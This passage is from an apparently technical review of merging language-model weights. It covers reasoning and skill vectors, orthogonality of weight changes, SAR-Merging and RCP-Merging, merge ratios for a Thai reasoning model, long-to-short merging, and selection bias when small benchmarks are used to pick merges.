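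The transfer worked well. The skill vector raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9% on questions about a passage that the model had trained on but was not given during the test. A vector learned only on film-related software tools raised the average success rate on 20 other tool categories from 21.9% to 32.2%, with gains in every category. On ten LooGLE documents, the merged model scored 44.6%, close to the 46.2% from 100 steps of reinforcement learning on those documents. That training took 91 minutes per document on eight GPUs.

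These results are better evidence than the reasoning vector is that weight changes from reinforcement learning can work in a model with different knowledge. They don't establish that orthogonality is the reason.

### Can orthogonal changes be added without harm?

Tang and colleagues also compared changes of the same kind. The average cosine was 0.031 between two fine-tuning changes and 0.026 between two reinforcement changes. These values are too large to be chance in a network of this size, but they correspond to angles of about 88 degrees. The paper nevertheless presents them as a clear contrast with the values for changes of different kinds. If being nearly at right angles made addition safe, merging two fine-tuned models would be almost as safe as adding a skill vector.

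The paper's proof that the two changes don't interfere depends on a strong assumption. Let A and B be the two changes to a layer's weights and x the layer's input. The changes add xA and xB to the output, and the average overlap between these is:

E[⟨xA, xB⟩] = trace(A Bᵀ Σ), where Σ = E[xᵀx]

If every component of the input has the same average square and no two are correlated, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and orthogonal changes have zero average overlap. Otherwise the average overlap may not be zero. For example, if a unit has two inputs and the orthogonal changes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the overlap is E[x₁²] − E[x₂²], which is zero if the inputs have equal average squares but 99 if those averages are 100 and 1. Layer normalisation, which Tang and colleagues appeal to, controls only the overall scale of the input. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches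 the same condition on Σ for ordinary orthogonality to be the right test.

Two weight changes with zero overlap in one layer may still interfere in the next, because that layer responds non-linearly to the sum of their effects. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) traces interference to a small interaction term whose direction matters more than its size, so a small measured overlap can still be harmful.

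One PaST experiment suggests that the skill vector and the changes from fine-tuning interact. Adding the vector after fine-tuning on the new documents gave 44.6%, but adding it before gave 36.5%. If the two changes were independent, fine-tuning would have changed the weights in the same way in both cases, and the order would not have mattered. The comparison used only ten documents.

Yuan and colleagues tested addition more directly. Their fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained parents averaged 44.1% and 45.5% on six mathematics benchmarks. They kept the largest 30% of each parent's weight change, rescaled it to its original length and added both at full strength, which gave 47.8%. Skipping the trimming lowered the average by 0.9 points, but the plain sum still beat both parents. TIES scored 37.8% and DARE 14.5%.

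They describe the parents as in severe conflict because 44.91% of the weights had moved in opposite directions. But two unrelated vectors would differ in sign on about half their entries, so this figure is roughly what near-orthogonal changes would produce. Simply adding the changes worked well, which suggests that the disagreement did little harm. TIES and DARE more likely scored low because neither handles the difference in size between the changes well. The experiment combined two ways of learning mathematics, so it doesn't show whether changes from medical or legal training could be added as easily.

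### Sparse changes and SAR-Merging

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, barely changes most weights. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined four GRPO models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found that 70% to 77% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. The distillation that produced their shared starting model left only 2.8% unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed as little as 5% of the weights. It also found sparse changes after fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers, so the source of the training text probably matters as well as the algorithm. Rounding may account for some of the sparsity, because the released files store each weight to only two or three significant digits.

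Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary merging swamps these sparse changes, which the standard formulas may halve, trim or drop. Their alternative, SAR-Merging, handles each weight according to which parents changed it:

1. If both parents changed the weight in the same direction, add the two changes. If only one parent changed it, keep that change.
2. If the changes have opposite signs, keep the one from the parent that is more sensitive to that weight. The sensitivity is S = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ)²], the average squared gradient of the log-probability of an answer y to a question x. A small calibration set, such as some GSM8K questions, is enough to estimate it.
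3. Among the changes made by only one parent, take the smaller half, drop 20% of them at random and divide the survivors by 0.8, as DARE would.
4. Multiply the result by a merge ratio and add it to the base model.

In the earlier four-weight example, TIES kept the domain parent's −0.30 at weight 3 because it was larger in magnitude. SAR-Merging would keep the reasoning parent's +0.03 if that parent's answers were more sensitive to the weight. At weight 1, where the parents' changes have the same sign, it would add them to give +0.22.

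The table shows results, in percent, for three merges. The first two each combine two mathematics models, and the third combines a mathematics model with a coding model.

| Merge and benchmark | Parents | Starting model | Linear average | SAR-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B maths: GSM8K | 58.6 and 67.2 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 68.3 |
| 1.5B maths: MATH | 52.8 and 67.5 | 33.9 | 47.3 | 58.7 |
| 7B maths: GSM8K | 87.3 and 90.8 | 86.0 | 82.4 | 86.6 |
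| 7B maths: MATH | 72.5 and 80.1 | 71.5 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| 1.5B maths and code: GSM8K | 58.6 and 4.8 | 57.2 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| 1.5B maths and code: MATH | 52.8 and 57.3 | 33.9 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| 1.5B maths and code: HumanEval | 32.9 and 36.6 | – | 15.2 | 30.9 |
| 1.5B maths and code: MBPP (short programs) | 28.8 and 30.0 | – | 10.6 | 22.4 |

SAR-Merging beats the linear average in every row. Removing the sensitivity rule lowered the 7B MATH score from 70.8% to 63.5%, so that rule accounts for most of the method's benefit. The merges are still hard to recommend, because the mathematics parent alone writes better code than its merge with the coding model, and all three 7B merges tested scored lower on MATH than the model the parents started from. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a merge usually falls short of its better parent.

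They attribute the losses to independent reinforcement runs finding unrelated, nearly orthogonal shortcuts, which break when merged. The overlap figures support this explanation for only some of the pairs. In the 7B pair shown in the table, both parents changed the same 11.5% of the weights, and about half of those changes had opposite signs, as you would expect if the directions were unrelated. In the mathematics and coding pair, both parents changed the same 18.5% of the weights and about nine in ten of those moved in the same direction, yet linear averaging still more than halved the HumanEval score.

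Some of the losses may come from grading errors. The coding parent scored 57.3% on MATH's competition problems but only 4.8% on GSM8K's much easier grade-school problems. The scoring program probably failed to find the model's answers on GSM8K, and the same could happen with a merged model.

Ren, Lu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026). They trained specialists in five tasks from Llama-3.1-8B and merged them in pairs. With TIES, reinforcement-trained specialists lost 7.1% of their average score, compared with 19% for fine-tuned ones. With plain averaging, the losses were closer, at 17% and 22%. On three of the tasks, the advantage also held for Llama-3.2-3B and a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports little interference between nearly orthogonal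 specialists.

The two studies differ enough in design that both sets of results could be right. Ren and colleagues controlled the training of every specialist and merged models for different tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues used public models from different teams and mostly merged models for the same task. The evidence does not yet support a general rule that models trained with reinforcement learning merge badly.

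### Distilled and reinforcement-trained parents

Many studies that merge reasoning models with domain models use a distilled parent. Most of the results above concern reinforcement learning.

| Work | Starting models | Reasoning change |
|---|---|---|
| Zbeeb and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, minus a fine-tuned copy |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base and Instruct | Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on documents |
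| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, at 1.5B on top of distillation |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama 3, 3B and 8B; Mistral, 24B | Reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning plus fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions |

If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the usual distilled parent, resembles the 1.5B version, training changed nearly all its weights, and the argument for protecting sparse changes doesn't apply. Its task vector probably carries much of the knowledge and style of the samples it was trained on, and may be large enough to overwhelm the changes from a lightly trained domain parent. Yuan and colleagues' study comes closest in the table to testing a distilled parent, because they fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, but they merged the result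 with another mathematics model.

The 1.5B models in *Sparsity Curse* could already write a long chain of thought before reinforcement learning, because they started from a distilled model. When Wu and colleagues merge them, the merged model gets that ability from the distilled model, even if merging damages the changes made by reinforcement learning. Adding only those changes to a medical model would leave out what the distilled model had already learned. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes research in which reinforcement learning mainly refines skills within limits set by earlier fine-tuning. If so, the refinement may be of little use to a model that lacks the underlying skills.

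### Reasoning skill or the habit of writing at length

A merged model that writes longer answers may score higher because it reasons better, because the extra working helps it use skills it already had, or because a grader finds more to accept. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Reasoning Vectors* includes an example in which orderly working hides an error. In the question, 240 applicants fail the second stage of a selection process, and some of them may submit a portfolio. The model with the added vector sets out each stage neatly and reaches 294, which Zbeeb and colleagues present as correct. But it takes the portfolio group as a ninth of 360, even though it has just calculated that 240 people failed. The GSM8K gains persisted when questions had irrelevant numbers added or their sentences shuffled, which makes memorised questions a less likely explanation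 but doesn't rule out better formatting.

PaST's question-answering results have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 supplied the training reward and also judged the final answers, so the vector may partly encode what GPT-4.1 accepts. In one published example, the correct answer is the single word "Directives", and the merged model writes a long paragraph that contains the word along with some contradictory claims. The tool-use results are more persuasive because extra text doesn't complete a task. In one example, the task involves an Instagram account that is private, and the fine-tuned model goes on to call three tools that don't exist. The model with the skill vector takes fewer steps: it tries the second link, reports that the account is private and stops. However, the reward included marks for correct formatting, so some of the average gain in tool use may not come from reasoning.

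Controls for length would make the comparison clearer. Researchers could give the domain model and the merged model the same prompt and token limit, then compare them at equal answer lengths, including lengths short enough to suit the domain model. They could also build a control vector from a model fine-tuned on long answers with scrambled or incorrect working. If that vector raised scores as much as the reasoning vector, length or format would be the more likely explanation for the gain. The same controls would suit *ReasonAny*, which looks for reasoning in weights with small gradients, and experiments that vary the merge ratio, where accuracy and answer length can rise together.

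## How the merge ratio trades reasoning against domain skill and answer length

Giving the reasoning parent a larger share of a merge usually improves the merged model's mathematics, but it also lengthens the answers and weakens the domain parent's skill. The merge ratio therefore controls three things that a user would rather set separately. Experiments on a Thai model show the drawbacks of using a single ratio and how much varying it between layers helps.

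### Teaching a Thai model to reason

*An Open Recipe* (Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, February 2025) merged two 70-billion-weight models from the Llama 3 family. The domain parent, Typhoon2 70B Instruct, is a Llama 3.1 model with further pretraining and instruction tuning in Thai. The reasoning parent is DeepSeek-AI's 70B distillation of R1. It solved 63.3% of the AIME 2024 problems in English, compared with Typhoon's 10%, but it often replied to Thai users in Chinese or in a mixture of languages. Only 19% of its responses passed a test of language accuracy, which ignores whether the answer is right and requires only that the response use no script other than Thai and English and contain more Thai than English.

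Before merging, Pipatanakul and colleagues fine-tuned Typhoon on 17,000 English examples of R1's reasoning. They added 2,000 of these examples with the question and solution translated into Thai and the reasoning left in English. The fine-tuning took at most 15 hours on four GPUs and cost about $120. The full recipe therefore requires training, although the merge itself does not.

They then combined the two models with DARE and a weighted sum, giving DeepSeek either 25% or 75% of the total. They report that the 75% merge did better across their benchmarks, including the reasoning ones. But their settings files show that the drop rate changed with the ratio. They kept all of the larger contributor's weight changes and a random 30% of the smaller one's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio.

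The better merge passed the language test only 59.8% of the time. Pipatanakul and colleagues suspected that early and middle layers handle comprehension and abstract thinking while later layers produce fluent text, so they kept DeepSeek's share at 75% up to layer 53 and then reduced it steadily to 12.5% at layer 80. The pass rate rose to 87.6%.

The reasoning columns below show the mean of the percentage scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. A judge model scores Thai conversation out of ten.

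| Model | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Thai | Thai conversation | Language accuracy | Responses with a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2 | 38.7 | 33.5 | 7.36 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek distillation | 72.1 | 60.5 | 6.33 | 19.0 | 84.2 |
| Merge, 75% DeepSeek throughout | 64.9 | 64.9 | 6.95 | 59.8 | 100.0 |
| Merge, DeepSeek share tapered | 64.2 | 60.1 | 7.16 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
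| Tapered merge, better fine-tuning data | 71.2 | 62.5 | 7.18 | 96.0 | 99.9 |
| Tapered merge, no fine-tuning | 65.3 | 45.1 | 5.84 | 90.8 | 65.0 |
| Better fine-tuning data, no merge | 39.5 | 39.7 | 6.41 | 98.6 | 97.7 |

With a constant 75% share, the merged model scored about 7 points lower than DeepSeek on English reasoning and about 4 points higher in Thai. Tapering the share barely lowered the English score further. It lowered the Thai score by 4.8 points, though three AIME problems account for most of that drop.

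Tapering also lowers DeepSeek's average share across the network to about 64%, so some of the gain in language accuracy may come from using less of DeepSeek overall rather than from varying its share by layer. A merge with 64% in every layer would separate the two explanations, but Pipatanakul and colleagues don't report one.

The last two rows show what each step contributes. Fine-tuning alone taught Typhoon to write a reasoning trace almost every time, but its English reasoning score barely changed, so the model had learned the format without much of the skill. Merging alone added most of the skill, but mainly in English, and fine-tuning before the merge made it work in Thai as well. Using either step alone gave worse results than combining them on almost every measure. The exceptions are that the merge without fine-tuning is a point ahead on English LiveCodeBench and the unmerged model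 has higher language accuracy, although Pipatanakul and colleagues describe both as worse on all benchmarks.

The better fine-tuning data contained 6,500 Thai translations and 500 of R1's answers to general Thai prompts. When Pipatanakul and colleagues added another 20,000 general instruction examples, English AIME accuracy fell from 63.3% to 43.3%, a loss of six problems. The recipe also worked on a second domain parent, Sealion v3 70B, which specialises in South-East Asian languages. Its average Thai reasoning score rose from 30% to 62%, and its language accuracy stayed at 90%. Both domain parents come from the Llama 70B family, so these results don't show whether the same taper would suit a smaller model or one with a different layout.

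### What happens between the two ends

Three ratio settings are too few to show the shape of the trade-off. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio from entirely one parent to entirely the other for two pairs of Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models. The models in the first pair have 4 billion weights each and are dense, so every token passes through all the weights. Those in the second have 30 billion each and are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. They compared seven merging methods, including averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE, on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond and a creative writing test.

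Plain averages of the parent models worked at every ratio Lan and colleagues tried, although the distance between the parents gave them reason to expect trouble. That distance was 7.9% of the length of the Instruct model's weight vector for the 4B parents and 3.8% for the 30B parents, compared with about 0.6% for two successful merges in the original DARE experiments. When Lan and colleagues applied DARE with a 50% drop rate to the difference between two of these parents, the model lost nearly all its language ability.

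Accuracy and answer length changed slowly while the Thinking model's share was small, then climbed quickly as that share rose from about 0.6 to 0.7. Lan and colleagues repeated the sweep across this range in steps of 0.01, running each test 20 times. For the 30B pair, most of the improvement on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, it came between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT, the hardest of the three, scores didn't begin to rise substantially until about 0.69.

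Yang, Si and colleagues, whose results on the 4B pair appeared earlier, saw a smooth rise instead. Their equal mixture gained about 70% of the difference between the parents. The two findings may be compatible. If each benchmark jumps at a different ratio, an average over five benchmarks of mixed difficulty will look smoother than any of them.

Some merges are more accurate than the Thinking parent and also give shorter answers. With plain averaging, this happened at a share of 0.8 for the 4B models and 0.7 for the 30B models. Lan and colleagues call this a Pareto improvement, meaning an improvement in at least one measure with no loss in the others. It is an improvement only over the Thinking parent, because the Instruct model generally still gives shorter answers than any merge.

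To explain this, Lan and colleagues suggest that moving from the Instruct model's weights towards the Thinking model's resembles gradually training the first into the second. On this view, late training mostly made the answers longer, and a merge at 0.8 undoes some of it. They concede that Qwen's developers didn't train the Thinking model that way and that the idea has no mathematical support yet.

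The merging formula mattered less than the ratio. The established methods gave similar trade-offs, except for TIES, which did poorly on the 4B pair. Even crude rules, such as copying the Thinking model's weights into the Instruct model only where the two differ most, produced working models. GPQA scores held fairly steady. Creative writing scores dropped at some ratios, which Lan and colleagues attribute to inconsistent formatting, including stray reasoning tags, rather than worse prose.

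In a medical or legal merge, the jump may occur at a different ratio or not at all. If it does occur near 0.65, an equal mixture would leave out much of the ability to solve hard problems, while a reasoning share safely above the jump would keep only about 30% of the domain parent's changes. The default equal mixture is a poor first guess in either case, and a sweep should test more ratios in the upper range.

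### Merging to shorten answers

Several groups have merged a reasoning model with a quicker one solely to save tokens, a method called long-to-short merging. Their results are relevant to domain merges because most domain parents also answer briefly, so a merge ratio that brings in their knowledge also shortens the merged model's answers.

An early example is Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), averaging the weights of its long-reasoning version with those of a short-reasoning one produced a model that used tokens much more efficiently and lost very little accuracy.

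Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) then compared many formulas in *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*. They did best with methods that use activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes text, provided that they had a suitable calibration set. Another survey, *Don't Overthink It* (2025), summarises their main result as answers up to 55% shorter with no loss of quality. Tests on 7B Qwen models in *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) gave similar reductions of 34.6% with plain averaging and 53.0% with TIES.

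Model size affected the results, as *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* also describes. Merged models with 1.5 billion weights struggled to acquire long reasoning at all. At 14 and 32 billion, Wu, Yao and colleagues found it very hard to shorten answers without losing accuracy. The good results came mostly from models of around 7 billion weights, so a ratio tuned at that size may not work for a 32-billion-weight medical merge.

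Later methods give each layer its own ratio. ORCA and the older AIM set these ratios using activation statistics, such as the size of the activations or the share that are outliers. Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, argues that a model's output doesn't change in proportion to the merge ratio, which fits the jumps that Lan and colleagues found. Xia's method measures sensitivity with squared gradients, much as SAR-Merging does, but computes them on random tokens, so it needs no calibration set. A 7B model merged this way scored 90.2% on MATH-500, compared with 84.0% for a TIES merge guided by activations.

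Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, use curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. Their method, LHM, scores each layer by multiplying its estimated total curvature by the squared length of its reasoning change, and then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Layer l, with score S(l), gets the ratio:

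λ(l) = λ̄ + α(2S(l) − 1 − S̄)

Here λ̄ is the average ratio the user wants, S̄ is the mean score and α, set to 0.15, controls how much the ratio can vary between layers. Higher-scoring layers receive more of the reasoning model. In support of this, Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when they lowered the ratio by 0.2 in high-scoring layers than in others.

The formula gives a lower average than the user asks for unless every layer has the top score, because averaging both sides over all layers gives λ̄ − α(1 − S̄). If the mean score is 0.3, a user who asks for 0.70 gets about 0.60. For the Qwen3 models that Lan and colleagues tested, that error would span the whole range of ratios in which reasoning appears. Replacing the bracket with 2(S(l) − S̄) would correct the average.

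A fixed ratio also applies to every question, easy or hard. *QA-Merging* (2026) aims to build a merged model that reasons at length only when a question needs it. Ordinary merges already adjust their answer length to the difficulty of the question to some extent. The best LHM merge averaged 961 tokens on GSM8K and 3,712 on the harder AIME.

### How to read a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots accuracy against average answer length, with one point per merge. The table gives some of the points that Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured for merges of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

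| Model | Average accuracy (%) | AIME problems solved (of 30) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.8 | 2 | 1,088 |
| Plain average | 37.5 | 5 | 3,498 |
| TIES | 42.5 | 6 | 2,795 |
| ORCA with AIM | 45.6 | 7 | 2,390 |
| LHM with AIM | 48.8 | 8 | 2,126 |
| DeepSeek distillation | 47.3 | 9 | 5,276 |

On these figures, TIES can be ruled out because ORCA is more accurate and gives shorter answers. The plain average can also be ruled out because another model beats it on both measures. LHM beats ORCA and, on average accuracy, even the reasoning parent. However, LHM's figures come from its own developers and need some care. They claim in their abstract that answers are up to 93.1% shorter, but at 1.5B the largest reduction on any benchmark is 62%. They also report an average of 43.6% for one rival, ACM-TIES, although its six scores average 44.8%.

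A user who prefers to wait until another group has confirmed the LHM results has three candidates left: the short parent, ORCA and the reasoning parent. Moving from the short parent to ORCA adds 15.8 points and 1,302 tokens, or about 12 points per thousand tokens. Moving from ORCA to the reasoning parent adds another 1.7 points and 2,886 tokens, or 0.6 points per thousand.

The choice then depends on what a token is worth. If c is the number of accuracy points that a user would give up to save a thousand tokens, the best model is the one with the highest value of:

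accuracy − c × (tokens ÷ 1,000)

With c = 1, ORCA scores 43.2 and the reasoning parent scores 42.0. With c = 0.5, the reasoning parent scores slightly higher than ORCA. Their scores are equal when c is about 0.59.

An average score can hide losses on the hardest problems. On AIME, the reasoning parent solves nine problems, LHM eight and ORCA seven. A difference of one or two problems could be chance, but it is consistent with Lan and colleagues' results, which would predict that performance drops first on the hardest tasks as the reasoning share falls. Anyone who wants the merge for difficult cases should plot performance against merge ratio for difficult questions alone.

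Token limits can also distort the curve. If a test cuts off long answers and marks them wrong, the reasoning parent loses points it would have earned under a higher limit, and a merged model that gives shorter answers can seem to beat it.

The simplest way to choose a ratio for a domain merge is to set a minimum for the domain skill. A Thai service, for example, might require 85% language accuracy. That would rule out the merge with 75% DeepSeek throughout, despite its better Thai reasoning score, and leave the tapered merges. The user can then compare the remaining merges on accuracy and answer length. Pipatanakul and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so comparing their models on length would require new measurements.

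### Letting a program choose the ratios

Using a separate ratio for each layer or component gives too many combinations to try by hand. Evolutionary search automates the process. It generates a set of candidate settings, scores them, keeps the best, and combines and slightly alters those to make new ones. It needs a score for each merge but no gradients.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, describe such a system from the Korean company VIDRAFT. It describes each merge with 14 numbers. These include an overall ratio, separate ratios for attention (which moves information between tokens), feed-forward layers (which process each token) and embeddings (which represent tokens as numbers), and one ratio for each of six blocks of layers. Another of the numbers, τ, sets how far the program trusts an estimate of each component's importance, which Kim and colleagues compute from weight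 statistics and 123 probe questions:

final ratio = τ × (ratio from the estimate) + (1 − τ) × (ratio from the search)

The search first screens candidates with a score that takes little compute and doesn't require building the merged models. It then builds a few of the highest-scoring ones and tests them on reasoning benchmarks. For a 27B model, this took about five hours on one GPU.

In their main example, Kim and colleagues merge Qwen3.5-27B with a version fine-tuned on reasoning text from Claude Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, the parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%, a simple average of their weights scored 86.1%, and the evolved merge scored 86.9%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the merge's lead over the better parent is between one and two questions. Kim and colleagues averaged 30 runs, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.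 The merge also led on seven of the other eight benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3.9 points. The exception was MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where it scored 77.6% and the better parent scored 78.2%.

Kim and colleagues chose the final merge by its performance on reasoning benchmarks and don't say that these were separate from the benchmarks they report results on. You would expect a small lead over the parent models just from picking the best of several similar candidates on the same test.

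The paper credits much of the gain to the importance estimate, because setting τ to zero lowered accuracy to 84.4%. But this test kept the other 13 numbers, which the search had tuned to work with a τ of 0.56. Running the search again without the estimate would have been a fairer test.

At three model sizes, the evolved attention ratio settled between 0.15 and 0.32 and the evolved feed-forward ratio between 0.84 and 0.93. Kim and colleagues interpret this as keeping the original model's attention and taking the feed-forward layers mostly from the reasoning-tuned model. However, one of their two merge formulas multiplies the ratio by the original model's changes and the other by the reasoning-tuned model's changes. Anyone who wants to reuse these values should first check which formula the released code uses.

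### Why a small test picks the wrong merge

Scoring each candidate merge takes a lot of compute when the model reasons at length, so some searches use only a handful of questions. In one such search, *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (Niloy, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which layers of two small language models to include and how strongly to scale them. One method chose the layers first and then scaled only those, while the other scaled every layer at every step. After ten attempts each, the best merge scored 26.7% with the first method and 20.0% with the second. Niloy presents this as evidence for the first, more structured method, but a gap measured on so few questions may be due to chance.

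The test had 15 questions, so the structured search answered four correctly and the other search answered three. The smaller parent and a plain average also answered four. No merge beat the smaller parent, and Niloy gives no score for the larger one. Niloy acknowledges that the test is small and that the models are much smaller than current ones.

Testing many candidates makes the problem worse, because the top score partly reflects luck. Suppose ten merges all have a true accuracy of 25%, and their results on 15 questions are independent. Each has about a 15% chance of answering six or more correctly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The search would probably select a merge that scored at least 40%, even though all ten are equally accurate.

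A longer test reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 60% and 100 questions, that is 4.9 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good candidates will on average score about 2.25 standard errors too high, at roughly 71%. Real candidates share many weights and tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this overestimate somewhat.

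A test can also mislead by being too easy, even if it has many questions. In Lan and colleagues' 30B sweep, most of the gain on AIME 2024 had arrived by a ratio of 0.63, so someone tuning on that test could reasonably have stopped there, but HMMT scores had not yet begun to improve substantially. Tuning on a proxy made of short medical questions would probably lead to a ratio even closer to the domain parent, because a model can answer many of them without long reasoning.

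The tuning questions should therefore include some as hard as the intended work. The final comparison should test the merged model and both parents on the same questions, none of them used in the search. In the example with 50 candidates, the winner scored 71% in the search but would score about 60%, give or take two points, on 500 new questions.

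## Adding domain weights while protecting a reasoning model

A merge ratio makes room for the domain parent by scaling down the reasoning parent's changes. Several methods from 2026 keep the reasoning model at full strength and restrict what they add to it:

θ(merged) = θ(reasoning) + restricted change

RCP-Merging selects which of a domain model's weight changes to add, one weight at a time. RAIN-Merging removes the part of each change that would disturb the reasoning format. A method from ETH Zurich fine-tunes the reasoning model on plain domain answers, then adds back only a fraction of the resulting change. It is the only one of the three that needs training, and only before the merge.

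### How RCP-Merging scores each weight

For each weight, RCP-Merging either adds the domain model's change or keeps the reasoning model's value unchanged. Yang and colleagues base this choice on a sensitivity and a penalty, both computed from gradients on small calibration sets.

The domain sensitivity S estimates how much the domain model relies on a weight for a given example. It compares the model's loss L with the loss it would have if that weight were zero:

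S(i, k) = L(θ(domain)) − L(θ(domain) with weight i at zero) ≈ g(i, k) × θ(domain, i)

Here i is the weight, k is the example and g is the gradient of the loss. The approximation on the right avoids running the model again for each of seven billion weights. If a weight is 0.20 and its gradient is −0.02, S is −0.004. Setting that weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.004, so a negative score means the weight helps.

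The penalty R estimates the harm to reasoning from replacing the reasoning model's weight with the domain model's:

R(i) = ½ F(i) × (θ(domain, i) − θ(reasoning, i))²

F(i) is the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how much the model's reasoning depends on it.

### Fisher information as a measure of importance

A weight's Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability. SAR-Merging uses the same measure to resolve conflicts between parent models, and Yang and colleagues estimate it from reasoning examples. The gradients are squared because, in a trained model, gradients from different examples largely cancel. If half the examples push a weight up and half push it down, its average gradient is near zero, even though changing the weight would affect all of them.

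In a model that fits its data well, F also approximates the curvature of the loss, so moving a weight by a distance d raises the loss by about ½Fd². A move of 0.1 therefore adds about 0.5 to the loss when F = 100, but about 0.005 when F = 1.

Yang and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. They treat the reasoning model as a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before the domain data comes in:

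P(θ | domain data, reasoning data) ∝ P(domain data | θ) × P(θ | reasoning data)

Nobody can compute the last factor for a large network, so the method approximates it with a bell curve centred on the reasoning model's weights and narrower for weights with higher F. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that curve is −½ΣF(i)(θ(i) − θ(reasoning, i))², which is minus the sum of the penalties. The idea comes from a 2016 method by Kirkpatrick and colleagues for training a network on a new task without it forgetting an old one.

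The method keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, because the complete matrix for a 7B model would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, one for every pair of weights. It therefore misses pairs of changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. The bell curve approximation is reliable only near its centre, and a domain model may lie far from it. The result also depends on the calibration examples. Short worked solutions, for instance, may not show which weights the model needs for backtracking. Researchers also disagree about whether large gradients mark the weights that matter for reasoning. *RCP-Merging* assumes they do, while *ReasonAny*, which has the same lead author, Junyao Yang, assumes the opposite.

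### The vote and the final sum

RCP-Merging adds the two quantities together, with a coefficient λ(r) that sets the strength of the penalty:

C(i, k) = S(i, k) + λ(r) × R(i)

A domain change passes if C is negative for most of the domain examples. The penalty is the same for every example, so a change passes when the weight's benefit exceeds the penalty on most of them. This majority vote doesn't account for how much the change helps or harms each example, so a change that helps slightly on six examples and does serious harm on four still passes.

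The merged model is then:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + τ(reasoning) + λ(d) × M ⊙ τ(domain)

M is 1 where the vote passed and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The first two terms add up to the complete reasoning model. In the earlier four-weight example, the base weights are 0.50, and weight 3 is 0.53 in the reasoning parent and 0.20 in the domain parent. With λ(d) = 1, the merged weight is 0.53 if the vote fails and 0.23 if it passes. A domain change that passes can still overwhelm the reasoning change, as in task arithmetic, so only the vote protects the reasoning model. Yang and colleagues recommend λ(r) = 0.3 for 7B models and 0.7 for 1.5B models, but give no value for λ(d).

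### Conflicting signs in the published equations

The rule above follows the method's stated purpose. It differs from the equations in the preprint and the AAAI 2026 proceedings, which also differ from each other.

| Version | Sensitivity | Penalty | Domain changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint equations | Never negative | Negative | Those where the reasoning penalty outweighs the sensitivity |
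| AAAI equations | Never negative | Positive | None |
| Explanation in the text and appendices | Negative if the weight helps | Positive | Those whose benefit to the domain outweighs the penalty |

Both sets of equations take the absolute value of the sensitivity. The preprint also puts a minus sign in front of the penalty. Read literally, its rule favours changes to weights that matter a lot for reasoning and little for medicine, which is the opposite of the method's purpose. In the AAAI version, Yang and colleagues put the minus sign inside the absolute value, where it has no effect. C can then never be negative, so no domain change passes and the merged model is identical to the reasoning parent. They can't have run that rule, because their merged model scored 54.1% on MedQA and the reasoning parent scored 30.2%.

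The preprint's appendices support the explanation in the last row. One describes the prior as keeping the weights from straying too far. Another recommends a larger λ(r) for small models to constrain them more, which makes sense only if a larger value blocks more changes.

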